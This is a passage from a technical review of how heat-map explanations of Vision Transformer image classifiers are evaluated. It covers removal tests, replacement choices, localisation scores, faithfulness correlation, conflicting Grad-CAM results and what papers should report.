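A map from a model with registers should therefore be reported with the share of attention it leaves out. In timm, `A[0, :, 0, :model.num_prefix_tokens].sum(-1)` gives this share for each head, covering the class token and all registers. A no-operation sink can receive a large share and contribute nothing, so comparing the length of $\sum_j A_{0j}V_j$ over the patches with its length over the registers is better still.

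## Testing whether the maps reflect the model's decision

The score of a removal test depends not only on the heat map but also on how the tester hides the patches, which class they follow and which maps they compare. Several studies from 2026 show that these choices can determine the result.

### What a removal test assumes

Hiding a patch takes its content away and puts something else in its place. For a class probability $f$, an image $x$ and a copy $x'$ with some patches replaced, the drop in probability has two parts:

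$$f(x)-f(x') = \Delta_{\text{lost content}} + \Delta_{\text{replacement}}$$

A removal test attributes the whole drop in the model's score to the lost content. This is reasonable if the replacement has no effect of its own on the score. But a black square on a lawn has sharp edges and a colour that doesn't belong there, and the training images may have contained nothing like it, so the square itself may affect the score.

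Suppose a model gives "dog" a probability of 0.90, but a single black square anywhere in the image lowers it to 0.35. A map that ranks the dog's patches first will then produce almost the same curve as a random order. Replacing patches with black squares can also favour one map over another, because the result depends partly on the shape of the removed area. Following a map with one compact peak removes a single block, while following a scattered map removes many small squares and creates more edges.

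An older remedy is to retrain the model on images with the same pixels removed, so that such images are no longer unfamiliar to it. Poolpol and colleagues report that Hooker and colleagues did this in 2019 and found that several methods performed about as well as random rankings. But the retrained model is no longer the one the maps were meant to explain.

Because removal curves use only the order of the patches, even a good score doesn't justify reading brightness as an amount of evidence.

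### Four ways to hide a patch in breast MRI

In September 2026, Poolpol and colleagues measured how much the replacement matters. They used 1,022 MRI scans from the ODELIA Breast MRI Challenge, each showing one breast and labelled as no lesion, benign lesion or malignant lesion. Their classifier processes each slice of a scan with a Vision Transformer and combines the slices with a second transformer. They trained it on 792 scans, and its accuracy on 116 test scans was 0.57.

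They argue that the low accuracy doesn't invalidate the test, since a faithful map should reflect a weak model's decisions as well as a strong one's. That is right in principle, but a less confident model starts from lower probabilities, so the curves have less room to fall. The margins of error are also wide with 116 scans.

The study covered seven methods, five of which use class gradients. It removed patches in steps of 5%, in four ways. Black replacement set a patch to ten standard deviations below the average intensity, and white replacement set it to ten above, both outside the range of the test scans. A third method used the lowest intensity in the scan. The fourth, attention masking, left the pixels unchanged and blocked attention to the patch inside the model. The table gives the deletion scores of the class-specific maps. Lower scores are better.

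| Map | Black | White | Lowest intensity | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Gradient attention rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.373 | 0.377 | 0.412 |
| GMAR | 0.355 | 0.369 | 0.376 | 0.412 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |

With black patches, every method scored between 0.346 and 0.358, and the random order scored 0.355. A model that could no longer tell the three classes apart would score about one third. The first few black patches probably ruined the prediction, so the order hardly mattered. With attention masking, the random order scored 0.512 and the best two methods scored 0.336, a difference far larger than the margins of error.

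In Poolpol and colleagues' figures, the ranking of methods depends less on the replacement than they conclude. Grad-CAM and gradient attention rollout took the top two places under all four replacements, and the differences between them were at most 0.010, well within the margins of error. HiResCAM came last each time, although a second table in the paper gives GMAR a score of 0.445 with attention masking, which would put it behind HiResCAM. The distance from random changed most, and it determines whether a test can detect any difference between methods.

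Lowest-intensity replacement worked almost as well as attention masking, so the problem was replacement values that no scan contains, rather than dark patches. Attention masking assumes that the model can handle missing tokens, which most models never see during training, but it adds no false edges or colours.

### How much of the lead comes from knowing the class

The deletion curve tracks the probability of one class, which favors maps made for that class. To measure this advantage, Poolpol and colleagues built a class-agnostic version of each gradient method. They averaged each method's maps over the three classes and used the absolute value of the gradients instead of their positive part. The table repeats the results of the attention-masking test, with GMAR's score taken from the paper's second table.

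| Map | Class-specific | Class-agnostic |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.336 | 0.475 |
| Gradient attention rollout | 0.336 | 0.409 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.412 | 0.403 |
| HiResCAM | 0.417 | 0.421 |
| GMAR | 0.445 | 0.444 |
| Last-layer attention | – | 0.407 |
| Attention rollout | – | 0.413 |

Compared with plain last-layer attention, gradient attention rollout loses its whole lead and Grad-CAM falls well behind. Their advantage seems to come largely from information about the class. The advantage is real, since a class-specific map should contain this information. But a gradient method may beat attention rollout in such a test because it uses this information, without following the model's computation more closely.

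Grad-SAM, HiResCAM and GMAR all use class-specific gradients, but none did better than last-layer attention on deletion. On insertion, HiResCAM did slightly better than last-layer attention (0.583 against 0.562, where higher is better), so deletion and insertion can rank the same methods differently.

The class-agnostic versions also switch to absolute gradients, which lets evidence against a class add to the map. Either change could explain Grad-CAM's large loss. Averaging the original maps over the classes, while keeping the positive gradients, would separate the two effects.

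### Thirteen methods on eight models

The breast MRI study used one model, so it can't show whether its ranking would hold for other models. The August 2026 benchmark by Nishankar and colleagues compared 13 methods on eight pretrained ImageNet models. One was a convolutional network, one was ViT-B/16, and the other six were newer designs such as Swin and EfficientViT. Each method explained the model's predicted class for each photograph in a fixed set with human-drawn object outlines.

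For each model, the methods were ranked by pointing score, which here counts a hit anywhere in the object's box. The rank correlation between two models averaged 0.35 (95% interval 0.21 to 0.48), where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones. The correlation was only 0.17 between the convolutional network and EfficientViT-B2.

This is good evidence against choosing a method for a Vision Transformer based on how well it did on a convolutional network. But it concerns pointing, so it provides little evidence about whether faithfulness carries over. Eight of the eleven methods also scored 0.92 or higher on the convolutional network, so tiny differences decided their ranks, which may lower the correlation.

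The next table shows selected results for ViT-B/16. RISE averages thousands of random masks, weighting each by the model's output for the masked image. Petsiuk and colleagues introduced it in the same paper as their deletion and insertion tests. Grad-CAM++ is a variant of Grad-CAM that weights positions by a ratio of higher-order derivatives. Instability is the largest change in the map across three slightly altered copies of the image. The faithfulness estimate is the correlation between the map's values and the drop in output when pixels are hidden in groups.

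| Map | Pointing | Instability (lower is better) | Faithfulness estimate (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.93 | 1.94 | 0.013 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.85 | 0.70 | −0.034 |
| AttnLRP | 0.83 | 0.93 | −0.025 |
| RISE | 0.73 | 0.19 | 0.089 |
| Attention rollout | 0.64 | 0.09 | −0.120 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.49 | 17.18 | 0.015 |

Attention rollout was the most stable of all 13 methods, but its pointing score was barely above a random point's 0.61, and it had the lowest faithfulness estimate. A map can be stable because it hardly responds to the image, and Nishankar and colleagues describe the rollout maps as nearly flat.

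The reliability of the pointing score depends on the sample size, which the benchmark reports as 1,000 images. The HiLRP paper by Nishankar and colleagues reports the same pointing scores for most of these methods but gives the sample size as 100. With 1,000 images, rollout's margin of error would be about 0.03, which makes its lead over a random point borderline. With 100, the margin would be about 0.09, too large to distinguish that lead from chance.

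Instability scores also depend on the software. For Grad-CAM on ViT-B/16, the widely used pytorch-grad-cam library gave 1.94, while the researchers' own short implementation gave 0.27 on 100 images, although both read the input normalisation of the last layer. Averages can also mislead. In the rerun, a few images with extreme scores, up to 523, raised the Grad-CAM++ average to 18.1, while the median was 2.0.

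### Why box-based scores saturate

A human-drawn box is easy to hit. In the benchmark's photographs, the average box covers 59% of the image, or about 116 of ViT-B/16's 196 patches, while the object itself covers only about 18%, or 35 patches. Most of the patches that count as a hit are therefore not on the object, and any map that peaks near the centre will score well. Grad-CAM scored a perfect 1.00 on Swin-B, MaxViT-S and MobileViT-v2.

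A stricter score adds up the map's values inside the object's exact outline and divides by the total. A random map would get 0.18.

| Model | Grad-CAM, pointing | Grad-CAM, share inside outline | VarGrad, share inside outline |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 0.93 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| Swin-B | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.39 |
| PVT-v2 | 0.84 | 0.43 | 0.53 |
| MaxViT-S | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.44 |
| MobileViT-v2 | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

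VarGrad measures how much the input gradients vary when noise is added to the image. It matched or beat Grad-CAM on five of the eight models, so Nishankar and colleagues attribute much of Grad-CAM's apparent dominance to the box. Their stricter score replaces the box with an outline, but it also counts the whole map instead of only its brightest point. A map with a faint glow over the background therefore loses points even if every patch on the object is brighter than every patch outside it. Checking whether the brightest point lies inside the outline would show the effect of the box alone.

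In a more informative control, the HiLRP paper by Nishankar and colleagues scored a fixed bright blob in the centre of the frame, which ignores the image. The blob reached the ceiling of the pointing game and beat every real method on overlap and on average precision, a measure of how well a map ranks object pixels above the rest. A high localisation score on photographs with large, centred objects therefore may not show that a method has located anything. Small or off-centre objects would be a harder test, as would several objects per image with a separate map for each.

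### Why faithfulness correlation failed to separate the methods

The benchmark also used faithfulness correlation, a common alternative to removal curves. For each image, the tester hides a random set of pixels, adds up the map's values for those pixels, and records the drop in the class score. The tester repeats this many times, then correlates the sums with the drops. A faithful map should give a clearly positive correlation.

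All the averages in the benchmark lay between −0.072 and 0.085, and a statistical test could not reject the hypothesis that all methods perform equally well (p = 0.57). In the HiLRP paper, Nishankar and colleagues attribute this to the models' robustness. If hiding an important region barely changes the score, the correlation cannot detect that region's importance.

The settings made this worse. Each repetition hid 224 of the image's 50,176 pixels, less than half a percent, and each image had only 20 repetitions, although the software's default is 100. Correlations computed from 20 pairs of unrelated numbers have a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{19}\approx 0.23$, almost exactly the measured spread between images, so a single image's score was about as informative as chance.

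Taking the absolute value of every map before the test may also have hurt some methods. Hiding a patch that counts against the class raises the score, but taking the absolute value gives that patch the same sign as patches that support the class.

Nishankar and colleagues limit their conclusion to the settings they used. Their test did not distinguish the maps by faithfulness, but this doesn't show that the maps are equally faithful. Hiding larger regions and using more repetitions might reveal a difference between the methods.

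### Rollout and Grad-CAM on industrial images

Rollout had a lower faithfulness estimate than Grad-CAM on the benchmark's ViT-B/16, but it clearly beat Grad-CAM in an industrial study, *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*. The study trained a ViT-Tiny from scratch to sort maps of failed chips on silicon wafers into nine defect patterns. Its removal test set pixels to zero, which represents background in these images. The next table gives the results for one trained model on 198 wafers.

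| Map | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Attention rollout | 0.221 | 0.689 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.492 | 0.488 |
| RISE | 0.093 | 0.818 |
| Random order | 0.480 | 0.480 |

Last-layer attention scored 0.367 on deletion, averaged over three trained models, so including the earlier layers helped. RISE did best, but some of its lead comes from the similarity between its method and the test. RISE builds its maps by setting random regions to zero and measuring the output, and the test also sets regions to zero.

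The study attributes rollout's lead over Grad-CAM to rollout's direct use of the attention matrices, but two further results limit this argument. When pixels were blurred instead of set to zero, rollout's deletion score rose from 0.221 to 0.693, and Grad-CAM on a convolutional network had the best score of the four models, 0.559. Blurring a small area fills it in from its surroundings, so parts of a compact defect can remain, which disadvantages maps with small, sharp peaks. The study gives no random baseline for the blur test, so it isn't clear whether any of the maps still score better than chance.

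The ranking also reversed on MVTec AD, a set of photographs of manufactured objects with human-drawn defect outlines. Here the ViT-Tiny was pretrained on ImageNet, and its rollout maps had the worst deletion score of the four models' standard maps (0.770) but overlapped best with the defects (0.244, compared with at most 0.141 for the others). By these scores, the most plausible maps were the least faithful. However, the maps came from different models, and confidence falls more slowly in some models than in others whatever the removal order. Testing each model with a random removal order would have shown how much of the 0.770 was due to the map.

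### Why results for Grad-CAM conflict

Grad-CAM was among the best methods on breast MRI but close to random on wafers. It was very weak in Leem and Seo's supplement but the strongest method on ViT-B/16 in the pointing game. These differences likely come from the layer each study used, since the formula can be applied to many tensors.

| Study | Tensor hooked on the Vision Transformer | Grad-CAM's result | Comparison |
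|---|---|---|---|
| Poolpol and colleagues | not named | deletion 0.336 | random order 0.512 |
| *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing* | last encoder layer | deletion 0.492 | random order 0.480 |
| Leem and Seo | not named | overlap 0.065, removal score 0.069 | AG-CAM 0.521 and 0.369 |
| Nishankar and colleagues | input normalisation of the last layer | pointing 0.93 | random point 0.61 |

The two studies that name a layer fit this suspicion. Nishankar and colleagues chose the normalised tokens that enter the last attention step, where the patches still receive a gradient. The wafer study hooked the last encoder layer. If its code read that layer's output, every patch gradient was exactly zero and the map was blank. The paper does show a blank Grad-CAM map for the ViT in one example, and describes this as expected for a non-convolutional model. With a blank map, the order of the patches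 is arbitrary, which would explain a score so close to random.

This is an inference from the description and the picture, but a short check on the hooked tensor would settle it:

```python
g = torch.autograd.grad(scores[0, c], hooked)[0]   # images x tokens x 768
assert g[0, 1:].abs().max() > 0                    # patch tokens only
```

If the gradients were zero, the wafer study's comparison can't be used to judge Grad-CAM as a method. Zero gradients would also undermine the study's estimate that 42% of rollout's advantage over Grad-CAM on convolutional networks comes from reading attention directly, because the calculation uses the score of 0.492.

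Grad-CAM might still have failed on the wafers with a better hook. On the study's two convolutional networks, where the researchers confirmed that the gradients were not zero, it also did no better than a random order (0.486 against 0.498, and 0.544 against 0.508). Its maps there were little more than one bright quadrant, in nearly the same place for every wafer, and maps that coarse can't single out small defects, whichever network produces them.

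The choice of layer can't explain the other two studies' results until the layer is identified, and both results are compatible with several tensors. The breast MRI map was not blank, since it beat a random order by a wide margin. Leem and Seo's map was not blank either, because it marked about 7% of the average box, but its removal score was not far above zero, the score a random order would get.

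The conflict also comes partly from differences between the tests. A pointing score of 0.93 and a deletion score of 0.336 are good results on different tasks. In the benchmark, the Grad-CAM maps that scored so well on pointing had a faithfulness estimate of just 0.013. Measuring overlap at a fixed threshold also penalizes maps with a few high peaks.

To separate these causes, an experiment could compute Grad-CAM from both tensors on the same model and images, then run the pointing game and an attention-masking test on each map, with a random masking order for comparison. Until then, claims that Grad-CAM works or fails on Vision Transformers leave it unclear which version of Grad-CAM they refer to.

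### Earlier faithfulness tests and sanity checks

Wu and colleagues proposed SaCo in *On the Faithfulness of Vision Transformer Explanations* (2024) because removal curves ignore brightness. The tester sorts the pixels into groups from brightest to darkest and hides each group on its own. For every pair of groups, the score goes up by their difference in brightness if hiding the brighter one has at least as large an effect as hiding the darker one, and otherwise goes down by that difference. Dividing by the sum of all the differences gives a score between −1 and 1.

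Suppose three groups have total brightness 6, 3 and 1, and hiding them lowers the class probability by 0.20, 0.25 and 0.05. The first two groups are in the wrong order, because hiding the dimmer one lowers the probability more, so their brightness difference of 3 is subtracted. The other two pairs are in the right order, so their differences of 5 and 2 are added. Dividing by the sum of the three differences gives a score of (−3 + 5 + 2)/10 = 0.4.

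*AnswerMap* (2026) found that every method it tested was at most moderately faithful. Gradient-weighted attention combined across layers scored highest, Grad-CAM scored low, and plain relevance propagation was close to random. This is another poor result for Grad-CAM, and it supports the breast MRI study's finding that gradient-weighted rollout is among the better options.

*AnswerMap* reports a newer deletion test on a model that answers questions about images. The test greyed out an eighth of each image and counted how often a correct answer changed. On questions about text in photographs, the answer changed in 36.8% of cases when gradient-weighted attention chose the region, 9.5% when attention rollout chose it, and 8.2% when it was random. Blurring the region instead changed these figures by less than one percentage point, so results do not always depend heavily on how the region is obscured.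 The attention comes from the language part of the model, so the figures don't transfer directly to a classifier's class token.

Another way to test a map is to check whether it depends on what the model has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues replaced a network's trained weights with random ones and compared the maps before and after. They also trained networks on shuffled labels. Some methods produced nearly the same maps despite these changes, so those maps can't explain what the network learned, even if they outline the object well.

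Replacing the final classifier's weights with random numbers makes the class scores meaningless but leaves every attention weight unchanged. Last-layer attention and rollout use only the steps before the classifier, so their maps stay exactly the same and they always fail this version of the check. Randomising the attention layers does change their maps. Methods that use class gradients generally respond to both changes.

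In the HiLRP paper, Nishankar and colleagues report that HiLRP's maps depend on the learned weights. This dependence is a minimum requirement, since a map can change with the weights and still mark the wrong patches.

Similarly, computing the map on one image and scoring it on another shows how much of the score comes from a pattern that stays the same across images. *AnswerMap* includes this control, and its scores fell to chance. The convolutional networks in the wafer study produced nearly identical Grad-CAM maps, which would have failed this control.

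### What a paper needs to report

A heat map is evidence about a model only if readers know how the researchers computed it and how it compares with an uninformative map. Wall and colleagues list the details of the calculation that readers need, including the tensor, the layer and the differentiated score. The studies above show that readers also need the comparison.

| Report | Reason |
|---|---|
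| The largest patch gradient at the hooked layer | A blank map can pass for a poor method. |
| How the test hid patches, with the exact value or the masked layers | Black patches hid differences that attention masking revealed. |
| Results for a second replacement | Blurring reversed the order on wafers. |
| Whether the curve follows the predicted or the true class | The two differ whenever the model is wrong. |
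| A random order, tested on the same model | A deletion score of 0.35 can be excellent or no better than chance. |
| An image-blind central blob, for localisation tests | Centred objects reward any centred map. |
| A class-agnostic map, if the method uses class gradients | Knowing the class may account for the whole lead. |
| The number of images, the margin of error and any excluded images | Small leads may be noise, and errors are often the cases of interest. |
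| Which data served to choose the layer and other settings | Choosing the best-looking map selects for plausibility. |

*Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* recommends that researchers also decide what a map is for before choosing a test. They should use a localisation score if the map will guide an inspector to a defect. If it will support a claim about why the model raised an alarm, they should use a removal test, even if the map overlaps closely with the defect.

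Most papers print a few maps as illustrations, without running a benchmark. For these papers, testing the printed image is enough to support a modest claim. If a map marks 20 patches, the researchers can block attention to those patches in every layer and record how much the class score drops, then do the same for 200 random sets of 20 patches. If the score drops more for the marked patches than for at least 195 of the random sets, that is good evidence that the prediction for this image depends on the marked region. If the drop is about average for the random sets, the test doesn't support reading the map as an explanation, even if the map outlines the object perfectly.
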